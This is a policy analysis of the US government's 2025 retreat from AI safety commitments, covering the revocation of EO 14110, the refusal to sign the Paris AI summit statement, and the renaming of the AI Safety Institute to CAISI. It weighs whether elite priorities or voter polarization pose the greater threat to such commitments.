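# The 2025 US retreat from AI safety commitments without a polarized public

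## The three decisions and the argument built on them

Since 2023 several governments have made public promises about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). US President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the subject on October 30 of that year, and Britain hosted the world's first AI Safety Summit in November. An *AI safety commitment* is a government's public promise to test for, report on or limit risks from AI, whether or not the promise is legally binding. The retreat consists of three decisions in the first half of 2025 that moved the US government, under President Donald Trump, away from such commitments. Polls at the time found Republican and Democratic voters about equally worried about AI, which raises the general question of whether the people in office or a public split along party lines is the greater threat to these commitments.

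### January to June 2025

On January 20, 2025, hours after his inauguration, Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110). The revocation is one of 78 listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

On February 11, the United States declined to sign the joint statement that closed an international AI summit in Paris. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 60 signatories, including China, India and the European Union. Britain didn't sign either, though a government spokesperson told the BBC that the choice was "about our own national interest" and not about the US (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

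On June 3, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside the federal standards agency, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

None of the three decisions needed a vote in Congress. The first didn't because it was made by executive order, a written directive through which a president sets policy. No statute defines the term (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*), and an order has legal force only if it draws on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. Within those limits, a president can issue an order without Congress, including one that revokes a predecessor's. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes a labor policy that was reversed three times, each time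 within weeks of the White House changing parties. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their workers that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009.

Congress can make a policy more durable by writing it into a statute. A presidential order also does not always change much in practice. Obama ordered the closure of the Guantánamo Bay detention facility in his first week, and it was still open in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

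### Leaders, voters and what divides them

The argument about the retreat contrasts elites with voters. *Elite* here means people who make policy or shape it directly: the president and his staff, legislators, party leaders, major donors, and company heads. *Administration priorities* are the goals a president and his appointees choose to pursue, which can change with or without an election.

The terms that describe voters are easier to confuse. Suppose a town has two bowling clubs of 100 members each, and 50 members of each club support a plan to close the main street to cars. The town is evenly split, but knowing which club people belong to doesn't help predict their view of the plan. Then the head of one club endorses the plan and the head of the other opposes it. Over a few years, members move toward their own leader's position, until the plan has 60 supporters in the first club and 40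 in the second, and eventually 90 and 10.

The drift is *partisan sorting*, the process by which voters' views on an issue come to line up with their party. *Polarization on an issue* is the state in which the two parties' voters hold clearly opposed views. At 60 and 40 the clubs have begun to sort but are hardly polarized, while at 90 and 10 they clearly are. The totals for the whole town stay at 100 for and 100 against throughout.

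When the head of a club in the same town takes a side, that is a *party cue*, a signal of where a party or its leader stands, which voters may use to form their own view. *General partisan hostility*, which political scientists call affective polarization, is the dislike the two clubs' members would feel for each other even if nobody had thought of closing the street. *Salience* is how much an issue matters to voters when they choose a candidate. The street would have low salience if nearly everyone in town agreed about it but voted based on taxes.

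Political scientists also use "polarization" to mean the emptying of the middle ground in public opinion. *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, by the political scientist Fiorina, uses invented numbers to show that polarization in this sense and sorting can each happen without the other. It starts with 100 Democrats (70 liberals and 30 conservatives), 100 Republicans (70 conservatives and 30 liberals) and 100 moderate independents. If the moderates all become liberal or conservative and join a party, but each party keeps a dissenting wing of 30 percent, the public has polarized and the parties are no better sorted than before. If instead the 30 conservative Democrats and the 30 liberal Republicans swap parties, the parties are completely sorted but the public still has 100 moderates. Fiorina (2024), in *Once More Unto the Breach*, gives the Vietnam War as a real case of a bitterly split public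 with unsorted parties, since the Democratic Party then contained both the antiwar protesters and the police and construction workers who beat them.

Fiorina argues that the political class moves first and the attentive public follows. Delegates to the parties' nominating conventions had begun to diverge on abortion before the Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* decision of 1973, but ordinary Democrats and Republicans took nearly two decades after the ruling to do the same. Levendusky's *The Partisan Sort* likewise attributes sorting to the increasingly polarized terms political leaders use. Abramowitz (2013), in *What If the Pundits Are Right After All?*, argues that the electorate has polarized too, and not only the political class as Fiorina claims, but he also sees a close connection between elites and the mass public. Mason (2015) argues that sorting has itself strengthened Americans' political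 identities and polarized their political behavior.

### Five steps, and a gap before the last

The argument from the 2025 episode runs like this:

1. The US government withdrew AI safety commitments.
2. Republican and Democratic voters did not divide over AI.
3. The withdrawal followed a change in administration priorities.
4. So a retreat can happen without partisan sorting.
5. So the priorities of elites are the main threat to AI safety commitments.

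Each of the first three steps has named supporters, but each also has a weakness. For step 1, *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, counts Biden's executive order, EO 14110, among the gains that safety advocates made by working inside government, and calls those gains fragile because Trump rescinded it. The renaming is a less certain case of withdrawal. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who saw the change as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Declining to sign a new statement is also not, strictly speaking, a withdrawal. The rescission of EO 14110 is therefore the only clear case, but one is enough for the argument to proceed.

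Step 2 rests on surveys such as the Pew Research Center's, reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). About half of each party's supporters felt more concerned than excited about AI. But the parties differed widely over whether they trusted the United States to regulate it, so Step 2 is safer as a claim about worry than about policy.

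Carvao (2025) states step 3 directly in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, which reads the new name as a mark of "a deeper change in national priorities". According to Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden's AI executive order* (2025), Trump had promised during the campaign to revoke the order, and the 2024 Republican platform called it dangerous and accused it of imposing "radical leftwing ideas". So party conflict was present in 2025 at least in the language of party leaders, even if their voters had not picked it up.

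Steps 4 and 5 are inferences from the other three, and it would be wrong to attribute them to the people just named. Step 4 claims only that something is possible, and one case is enough to prove that. Step 5 is a ranking, which one case can barely support. For example, a fire in a house with sound wiring proves that fires can start without faulty wiring, but it is almost no evidence of whether wiring or cooking destroys more houses.

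The single case does little to constrain the ranking, as two scenarios with made-up figures illustrate. In the first, a new president has a one in four chance of dropping a given AI commitment when voters agree about AI, and a three in four chance when they are polarized. Polarization therefore triples the risk, but a president can still drop the commitment without it. In the second, the chance is one in two whatever voters think, so polarization makes no difference. The events of 2025 are consistent with both scenarios. Choosing between them would require cases in which voters had polarized, and also cases in which priorities changed and the commitment survived.

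Which threat is the "main threat" depends on how much damage each one does and how long the damage lasts, as well as how often it occurs. A president can sign an order restoring a policy that was removed the same way, but voters who have come to see an issue as part of their party's identity may take far longer to move back.

Step 5 also has a problem that more cases alone would not fix. It treats elites and sorting as rival causes, but if Fiorina and Levendusky are right, elites trigger sorting. A party's leaders turn against a policy, and its voters follow some years later. The agreement among voters in 2025 might therefore last, or it might only mean that voters have not yet followed their leaders.

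### The dispute over mass campaigns

The ranking matters because people who want governments to act on AI risk disagree about whether to mobilize the public. Some fear that a mass campaign would split voters by party and so endanger any agreement.

*Preventing AI Safety Politicization*, a post written for the effective altruism community (people who try to work out how to do the most good), states that fear directly. It borrows a model from the political scientists Baumgartner and Jones, in which an issue can be in one of two states. In the first, a small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups handles the issue, and policy changes in small steps. In the second, the parties fight openly over it, and policy changes abruptly. Crises and social movements can push an issue from the first state into the second. The worst outcome in the post is that one party comes to oppose AI safety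 measures completely, which would leave "little hope" of averting the dangers in the long run. The author admits to not being an expert on the subject and concedes that even on guns, supporters of both parties back some restrictions.

Some people who run public campaigns share the worry. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, told Transformer that climate change had become polarized in the United States and that "we need to avoid this outcome at all costs". He wants to keep campaigning, with bipartisan messaging. Cathy Rogers, a consultant with the research group Social Change Lab, favors movements but grants that fear of polarization is a more reasonable ground for excluding the public than contempt for its understanding.

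Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, reaches the cautious conclusion by a different argument. He expects a movement to cling to outdated demands and be taken over by related causes with more popular appeal. He also thinks that organized campaigning would make genuine public support look manufactured, and that protesters' excesses would hurt the experts' reputations. He worries about AI becoming politicized, but thinks that will happen anyway through issues such as jobs. Most of his argument would hold even if voters never divided along party lines on AI.

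On the other side, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues for mobilizing the public. In its test of campaign messages on 1,063 respondents, risks to jobs and to children mobilized people most, and human extinction least. The paper argues that campaigns on everyday concerns can make AI a more salient political issue and so create "policy demand" for measures against its risks. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also considers the extinction argument the wrong way to build public pressure, although a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used it to win public backing from more than a hundred parliamentarians.

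Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026, goes further and treats the quiet approach as a failure. In it, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organized constituencies that turn up will shape the result. A reader replied on Transformer that using such tactics at scale risked making AI an openly polarized issue unless campaigners courted the right as well as the left.

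Step 5, if true, would weaken the case for keeping quiet. EO 14110 was revoked in 2025 even though voters had not split over AI, and low salience may even have made the order easier to drop. Step 4 is much less reassuring for campaigners, because polarization could still cause the next loss or make this one harder to reverse, even if it wasn't needed for this one.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the choice between these readings. Official documents record what the government withdrew and what it kept, and the history of each decision gives some idea of who wanted it. Surveys track the gap between the parties' voters before and after the retreat. Experiments test whether voters follow their leaders' cues on AI, and votes in Congress and at elections give some indication of how much agreement among voters matters. Statistical studies cover many executive commitments at once, whether or not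 they concern AI. In 2026 the same president's administration resumed testing AI models, which provides a second case for comparison.

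## The documents: what was withdrawn and what continued

The three decisions of 2025 differed greatly in how much they withdrew. When Trump revoked EO 14110, he ended a legal duty on the companies that build the largest AI models, although the government had barely begun to use it. The Paris statement that the United States declined to sign contained almost nothing about AI safety. The testing body that was renamed kept working, but with a different list of tasks.

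### The reporting duty in EO 14110

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covered subjects as far apart as civil rights and the sale of synthetic DNA. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but section 4.2 also applied to private companies. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a *dual-use foundation model*. This is a large, general-purpose AI model that is good at tasks that seriously endanger security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. The order listed three examples of such tasks: finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, evading human control through deception, and helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

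Commerce could set its own threshold for the duty. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to train a model up to the 10²⁶ threshold.

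Developers had to report:

- the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), and how they kept the weights secure;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done to reduce the dangers.

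The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over any results they already had on topics such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself. A company that had run no such tests had nothing to hand over. Section 4.2 also gave the government no power to stop a release, whatever the results.

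Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets a president collect information from companies to find out whether American industry can supply the national defense. The Commerce Department explained the connection to AI in the Federal Register (2024). Arms makers were already using AI in aircraft, tanks and missile launchers, it argued, so the government needed to know which powerful models existed, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. Some Republicans in Congress thought this misapplied the law, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*

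### One survey and an unfinished rule

The Commerce Department met its deadline. On January 26, 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models.

A survey collects information only once, and Biden had asked for it "on an ongoing basis", so in September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent rule. Every quarter, each company above the threshold would email the bureau its plans for the next six months. The bureau would send back detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that had dropped below the threshold would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. The bureau estimated that compliance would take all companies combined 5,000 hours a year.

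The Biden administration accepted public comments on the proposed rule until October 11, 2024, but left office without publishing a final version, as Americans for Responsible Innovation noted. On January 20, 2025, Trump froze all unfinished regulations, including this one.

The duty had done little by then. The bureau estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and that "all or virtually all models in use" fell below its threshold for models. The Defense Production Act also made the companies' answers confidential. But the bureau expected the duty to cover more companies over the next few years, so most of its value lay in the future.

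Some early verdicts on the revocation are fair about tasks that end, such as writing a guideline, but they don't account for a duty to keep reporting, which nobody can complete. The January 2024 survey, for example, could not cover models that companies had not yet thought of. *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, judged that the repeal itself had "little substantive impact" because agencies had essentially completed the tasks in EO 14110. The law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) likewise cites the Biden administration's own report that agencies had met their goals, apart from a few deadlines in 2025.

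The revocation removed the president's instruction to survey AI companies but not the legal power to do so. Congress had not changed the Defense Production Act, and Trump did not revoke the 2012 order that gave the bureau its authority to run surveys. On the bureau's own reading of the law, it could have sent AI companies another survey the next day.

No new requirement has replaced the old one. In June 2026 Trump ordered a scheme to give the government early access to new models. CIO Dive called this a "striking about-face", but companies can choose whether to join.

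### The orders of January 20 and January 23

Accounts of the retreat often treat two separate orders as one. The first, the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (January 20, 2025), revoked a list of earlier orders. EO 14110 appears on that list between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump criticized diversity programs, border policy and climate policy but did not mention AI.

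Revoking the order did not automatically cancel what agencies had produced under it. Trump told the heads of two White House policy councils to review all actions taken under the revoked orders, and told his National Security Advisor to review every national security memorandum issued under Biden.

The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), signed on January 23, dealt with AI alone. Its later sections do not revoke any AI policies, although Trump wrote at the start that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". The order sets a new goal, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and tells officials to review everything agencies had done under EO 14110. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the goal or might obstruct it. For changes that would take time, Trump told officials to grant every available exemption in the meantime.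 He also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memos on the government's use of AI, and his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

The two orders left the main parts of EO 14110 in different positions:

| Part of EO 14110 | Position on January 20, 2025 | Effect of the January orders |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers of the largest models | One survey done, permanent rule only proposed | Duty ended, rule frozen |
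| Reports from cloud companies on foreign customers who train large models | Rule proposed in January 2024, never final | Rule frozen |
| NIST guidance on the risks of generative AI | Published | Left in place, open to review |
| Budget office memos on the government's own use of AI | Final since March and October 2024 | Ordered revision within 60 days |
| National security memorandum on AI | Signed in October 2024 | Left in place, open to review |
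| Pilot of a shared national computing resource for AI research | Running, with an end date of January 2026 | Left running, open to review |

Americans for Responsible Innovation expected finished documents to survive and thought unfinished regulations and continuing programs were more at risk. But it expected the new administration to abandon the framing of two budget office memos, which contained special safeguards for uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. In April 2025 the budget office replaced both memos, dropping the old labels but keeping minimum safeguards for uses it now called "high-impact".

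Two days after Trump's revocation, the Wiley lawyers noted that two other Biden orders affecting AI, both from January 2025, were still in force. One was about building data centers on federal land. The other was about cybersecurity and set up research programs on designing secure AI systems.

The action plan followed in July 2025. *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings, lists "building an AI evaluations ecosystem" among the plan's main initiatives, along with removing red tape. So testing returned to official policy within six months of the revocation, but in a weaker form. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that the plan recommends what agencies "should" do but does not bind them.

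### The Paris statement

The Paris summit of February 2025 was the third in a series, and the United States had signed the main declaration, which was not legally binding, at both earlier summits. At Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023, the signatories recognized that the most capable AI models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm, and agreed to work together to identify the risks. In Seoul, in May 2024, a smaller group declared that safety, innovation and inclusivity were connected goals, and supported cooperation among national AI safety institutes.

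The Paris statement was not binding either, and its subject had changed. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes it as a very short text about access to AI, its effects on jobs, sustainability, and international cooperation on governance. The signatories agreed to three fairly concrete steps: to launch a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest, give more attention to AI's environmental impact, and create a network of observatories to study its effects on job markets.

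CSIS counts 61 signatories to the Paris statement, one more than appear on the list published by the Canadian prime minister. There were 29 at Bletchley and 11 in Seoul. Britain had capped attendance at Bletchley at 100 people, while France invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, which made agreement harder to reach.

The case against counting this statement as an AI safety commitment is strong. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because it considered the text extremely vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". According to CSIS, the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. The French hosts had already renamed the event from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit", so the 61 signatories had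 also moved away from the safety language used at Bletchley.

Of the three agreed measures, the observatories come closest to an AI safety commitment, since job losses are a risk governments could report on. As CSIS describes it, the Paris statement would not have obliged any government to test a model or limit what a company could release.

A government's refusal to sign such a text is weak evidence of its views on AI safety. A government that wanted much stricter rules could have declined for the Future of Life Institute's reasons. Britain's reasons were partly similar. A spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The United States reportedly objected to the statement's multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

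The refusal broke with American practice at the first two summits, but it did not cancel either of the earlier signatures.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute the day after Biden signed EO 14110, but set it up within NIST under powers the department already had, so the institute outlived the order's revocation. In January 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation expected the new administration to at least rename the institute to emphasize innovation and American leadership.

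CFR described the institute's original job as working with companies on trustworthy AI, tracking advances at the frontier and keeping commercial models from creating opportunities for misuse, such as the design of biological weapons. The institute also helped with tasks that Biden had given NIST in EO 14110, including guidelines for red-team tests and benchmarks for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

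Much of this is still in the list of tasks that the U.S. Department of Commerce published on June 3, 2025. CAISI would sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluate their models for national security risks, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would keep writing guidelines with the rest of NIST. It would also remain part of NIST, as acting director Burkhardt (2025) confirmed a week later in *NIST Announcements*.

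The clearest omission from the June 2025 list is the risk to human control. In EO 14110, Biden had named the evasion of human oversight through deception as one of the dangers of powerful models, and had asked companies for test results on self-replication. The list includes neither danger. Its closest item, "covert, malicious behavior", refers to AI systems made by foreign adversaries, so an American model that deceived its American developers would not obviously fall under any of the listed tasks.

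The omission may matter less than it seems. Commerce introduced its three named risks with the words "such as", which leaves room for others. More than a year later, the center still had a head of AI safety, the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Most of the additions concern foreign competition. Commerce asked the center to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign systems and look for hidden backdoors in them. Some of this is safety work, since a backdoor in a widely used model is dangerous wherever the model comes from. Another new task, guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, is harder to call safety work. If a foreign government wanted to require safety tests of American models, the center might now have to argue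 against them.

Companies had worked with the institute voluntarily, so the change lifted few limits, although Lutnick said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." For safety advocates, the institute's successor has the same weakness, because no company or agency is legally required to follow its advice.

### Money, staff and publications through 2026

The budget shows little sign of a retreat. Congress appropriated $55 million for NIST's work on AI in fiscal year 2026, including $10 million for CAISI, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brought the center's budget to about $15 million. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop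 (2026) reported. The administration requested $27 million for 2027.

Even the larger sum is small for the center's work. IFP estimated that a minimal version of the center would cost $26 million a year, and that the center would need at least $84 million to carry out everything in the action plan related to AI readiness. Transformer reported in July 2026 that Britain's equivalent had almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff.

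The British case also shows that an institute can evidently drop the word "safety" from its name and still do safety work. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, about four months before Lutnick's announcement, and the institute has remained productive. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities that the British testers found, and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have found some that nobody made public.

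CAISI published evaluations under its new name, including two that fit the new emphasis on foreign systems. In September 2025 it reported on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and on May 1, 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

The more serious setbacks came in the spring and summer of 2026:

- In April the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job.
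- In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that this happened while the White House was working out its June order, which then gave the center no role (Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026)).
- In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models.
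- In July the next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.

The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) objected to the halt to publication. In *CAISI Letter*, he asked the White House to let the center continue its work and publish as much of its research as possible. He particularly praised its reports on DeepSeek for helping American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

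His request seems to have had little effect. In November 2026 the center still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some of its work reaches the public through partners. In October the company Scale released a benchmark for the risks of AI in chemistry, the first from its partnership with the center (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that its testing has also continued.

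The center stopped publishing a year after it was renamed. During that year it issued evaluations and signed new agreements with companies, so the renaming alone cannot have caused the halt. The same administration made further decisions that stopped publication, with no presidential election in between.

### Substance or wording

The revocation of EO 14110 removed both substance and wording. Almost all of the lost substance was the reporting duty, since agencies kept or rewrote much of what they had produced under the rest of the order. Losing that duty had little effect in January 2025, because few if any models were above the reporting threshold. If the bureau was right to forecast that more companies would exceed it, the effect has grown since.

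When the United States refused to sign the joint statement in Paris, it gave up only wording. The statement had little to do with testing or limiting AI, and some of the strongest supporters of AI safety also rejected it.

The renaming mainly changed wording, but it also brought a small loss of substance, since the center's written mandate no longer mentions human control over American models. The halt to publication in June 2026 was a larger loss, because a public promise to test AI is worth much less if the public cannot see the results.

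## The record of decisions: who wanted the change and why

In December 2023, about a month after Biden signed EO 14110, Trump told a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that he would cancel the order once he was back in office. He argued for this on free speech grounds. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*, he claimed that Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's homeland security secretary, had used AI to censor political speech, and he promised to ban such censorship on his first day. The order's main requirement for companies, that they report on their largest models, had nothing to do with censorship.

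In July 2024 the Republican Party put the pledge to repeal Biden's AI order in its platform. The party still invoked free speech, promising AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing", but it also complained that the order held back innovation. Nelson and Fields-Meyer (2024), in *The AI Dangers of a Second Trump Presidency*, mention reports that Trump drafted and edited parts of the platform himself. Both had advised Biden on technology, so they are not neutral. If the reports are right, the platform is poor evidence that anyone else in the party was asking for repeal.

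Some conservatives objected instead to how Biden made the policy. In the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer, a fellow at the free-market think tank, called the pledge a backlash against making AI law "by executive decree". That objection would not apply to the same rules if Congress passed them.

AI was a small part of Trump's campaign. Fortune (2024) noted that he mentioned it once in his 92-minute convention speech, to say how much electricity it would need.

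### Investors and the campaign

Several technology investors also wanted the order gone, and their objection was much more specific than Trump's. TIME reported that in December 2023, the month of the Iowa rally, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz attacked attempts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D". Biden's order used the number of FLOPs, or arithmetic operations, to define which models companies had to report. Horowitz said his firm would support like-minded candidates and oppose those who threatened American technology.

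Trump and the investors grew closer in the summer of 2024. He went to a fundraiser at the home of David Sacks, a former PayPal executive, and appeared on All-In, a podcast that Sacks hosts with three other investors and entrepreneurs. In June, Trump said on another podcast that "tech guys" in California had given his campaign $12 million, adding, "They've never been into doing that."

Horowitz and his business partner Marc Andreessen then explained on their podcast why they supported Trump. Horowitz read out the platform's pledge to repeal Biden's order, called it a good plan and said he and Andreessen had discussed the proposals with Trump at a dinner. Andreessen had criticized one provision in particular, the government scrutiny of models above a computing threshold. This reporting duty was the main thing the revocation removed.

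Some of Trump's allies had already started drafting a replacement. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) reports that the draft called for large military AI projects and an immediate review of "burdensome" regulations. It also proposed "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models, so its drafters objected to the government being in charge of testing, not to testing itself. Staff of the America First Policy Institute, a nonprofit run by former Trump officials, worked on the draft, according to one anonymous source. The institute said the draft was not its official position, and the campaign said that only Trump or his authorized staff could announce policy.

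Once in office, Trump made Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) reported that Sacks was among the small group of officials who were to write the action plan. The White House said that Biden's order had put unnecessary burdens on companies and threatened American leadership in technology. Six months later, *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2025) traced the administration's AI agenda to the podcasts of Silicon Valley billionaires. One of those podcasts, All-In, co-hosted the event where Trump was due to present the plan.

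Andreessen wanted to speed up AI with minimal regulation, while Sacks described himself as a "techno-realist" somewhere in the middle, but both investors disliked what they saw as liberal bias in AI systems. In February 2024 Google released an image generator that drew America's Founding Fathers as Black, Latino and Native American men, and Sacks, Andreessen, Elon Musk and Vance all cited it as proof. Trump's complaint about censorship was compatible with theirs about "woke AI", and his order of January 23, 2025 called for systems "free from ideological bias".

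### The refusal in Paris

The US government did not explain why it refused to sign the Paris statement, according to the Law Gazette. The evidence for its reasons therefore comes from press reports and Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit.

On the first day of the Paris AI summit, the Times of London reported that the United States wanted the summit statement to omit existential risk (the risk that AI could end human civilization), AI's effects on the environment, and the United Nations. The AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cites this report in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI. He treats the better-known objection, to language on diversity and inclusivity, as speculation.

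Of these topics, only existential risk belongs to AI safety, and the French draft contained little about it to object to. In Transformer's *Leaked*, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called the draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". The other objections match positions Trump took on many subjects, so an administration with no particular view on AI could have refused to sign because of the passages on diversity and the environment.

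Vance's speech is better evidence about AI itself. Biden's vice president, Kamala Harris, had gone to Britain for the first summit in 2023 and called for quick legal protections against "the full spectrum of AI risk". Vance told the Paris audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He also said that AI must stay free of ideological bias and would create jobs rather than replace workers, and he complained that European laws on online content and data protection burdened American companies.

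Vance argued against safety rules partly on competition grounds. He said that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. He had made much the same point at a Senate hearing in July 2024. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green doubt that the administration meant it. They point out that although Vance had once called for breaking up Google, the new head of the Federal Trade Commission was signaling a retreat from strict enforcement against monopolies.

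*Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes Vance's caveat that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window". Richards (2025), a policy director at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, still praised the speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

Later statements continued the Paris speech's opposition to international rules and openly extended it to concerns about existential risk. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the UN Security Council that existential risk was an "ideological fixation", grouping it with social equity and climate "catastrophism" (CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*). A year after Paris, at the next summit, in India in February 2026, he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to The Korea Times (2026).

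Much less is publicly known about how the Commerce Department decided to rename the AI Safety Institute. CSIS reported widespread rumors in Paris that the institute would soon drop the word "safety", nearly four months before Lutnick announced the new name. The institute's head had also stepped down by then. It is unclear who pushed for the change.

### Four explanations

There is little sign that Republican voters pushed Trump into the retreat. AI had not become a top concern for voters by the summer of 2024, according to Fortune, so he had little reason to talk about regulating it often. His voters did not seem impatient with regulation either. In a June 2024 poll that TIME reported, 75 percent of Republicans preferred a careful approach to AI over a race to be first. Trump did present his pledge at a rally, and the complaint about censorship was probably meant to please the crowd, but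 that does not show that the pledge came from voters.

Lobbying by allies in the technology industry is a much better explanation. If it mattered, we would expect the allies to have had access to Trump, asked for something specific and gotten it, even where most voters preferred otherwise. Horowitz and Andreessen had dinner with Trump, Sacks got the White House job, and the provision Andreessen disliked is gone. Trade groups also wanted repeal. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, said it would be good for Americans and innovators.

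The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, though. Trump made his pledge in Iowa about six months before the fundraiser and the podcasts, and he gave censorship as his reason, not the cost of regulation. The investors may have talked to him earlier, but it is at least as likely that he already disliked the order and that they gave him better arguments and more money. Donors also tend to support candidates who agree with them, so a president doing what his donors want doesn't prove that they changed his mind. My best guess from the dates is that lobbying made the pledge firmer and shaped what replaced the order.

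If rivalry with China were the main motive, the government would remove rules that slow American companies, but it would also guard American technology and keep the best chips away from Chinese developers. Some of this happened. Andreessen warned against hamstringing the United States "while China lights up on this", Vance promised to stop authoritarian regimes from acquiring dangerous AI, and Lutnick told CAISI to look for hidden flaws in foreign systems. But in July 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD announced that the administration had approved sales of some of their advanced AI chips to China.

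Competition with China can also support opposite policies. The Biden administration had defended the reporting duty partly because it would help the government find out whether an enemy could steal powerful models. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained that whenever people raised jobs, air, water or children, officials would answer, "But what about China?" Because officials can use this argument against almost any rule, it does little to explain why they dropped this one.

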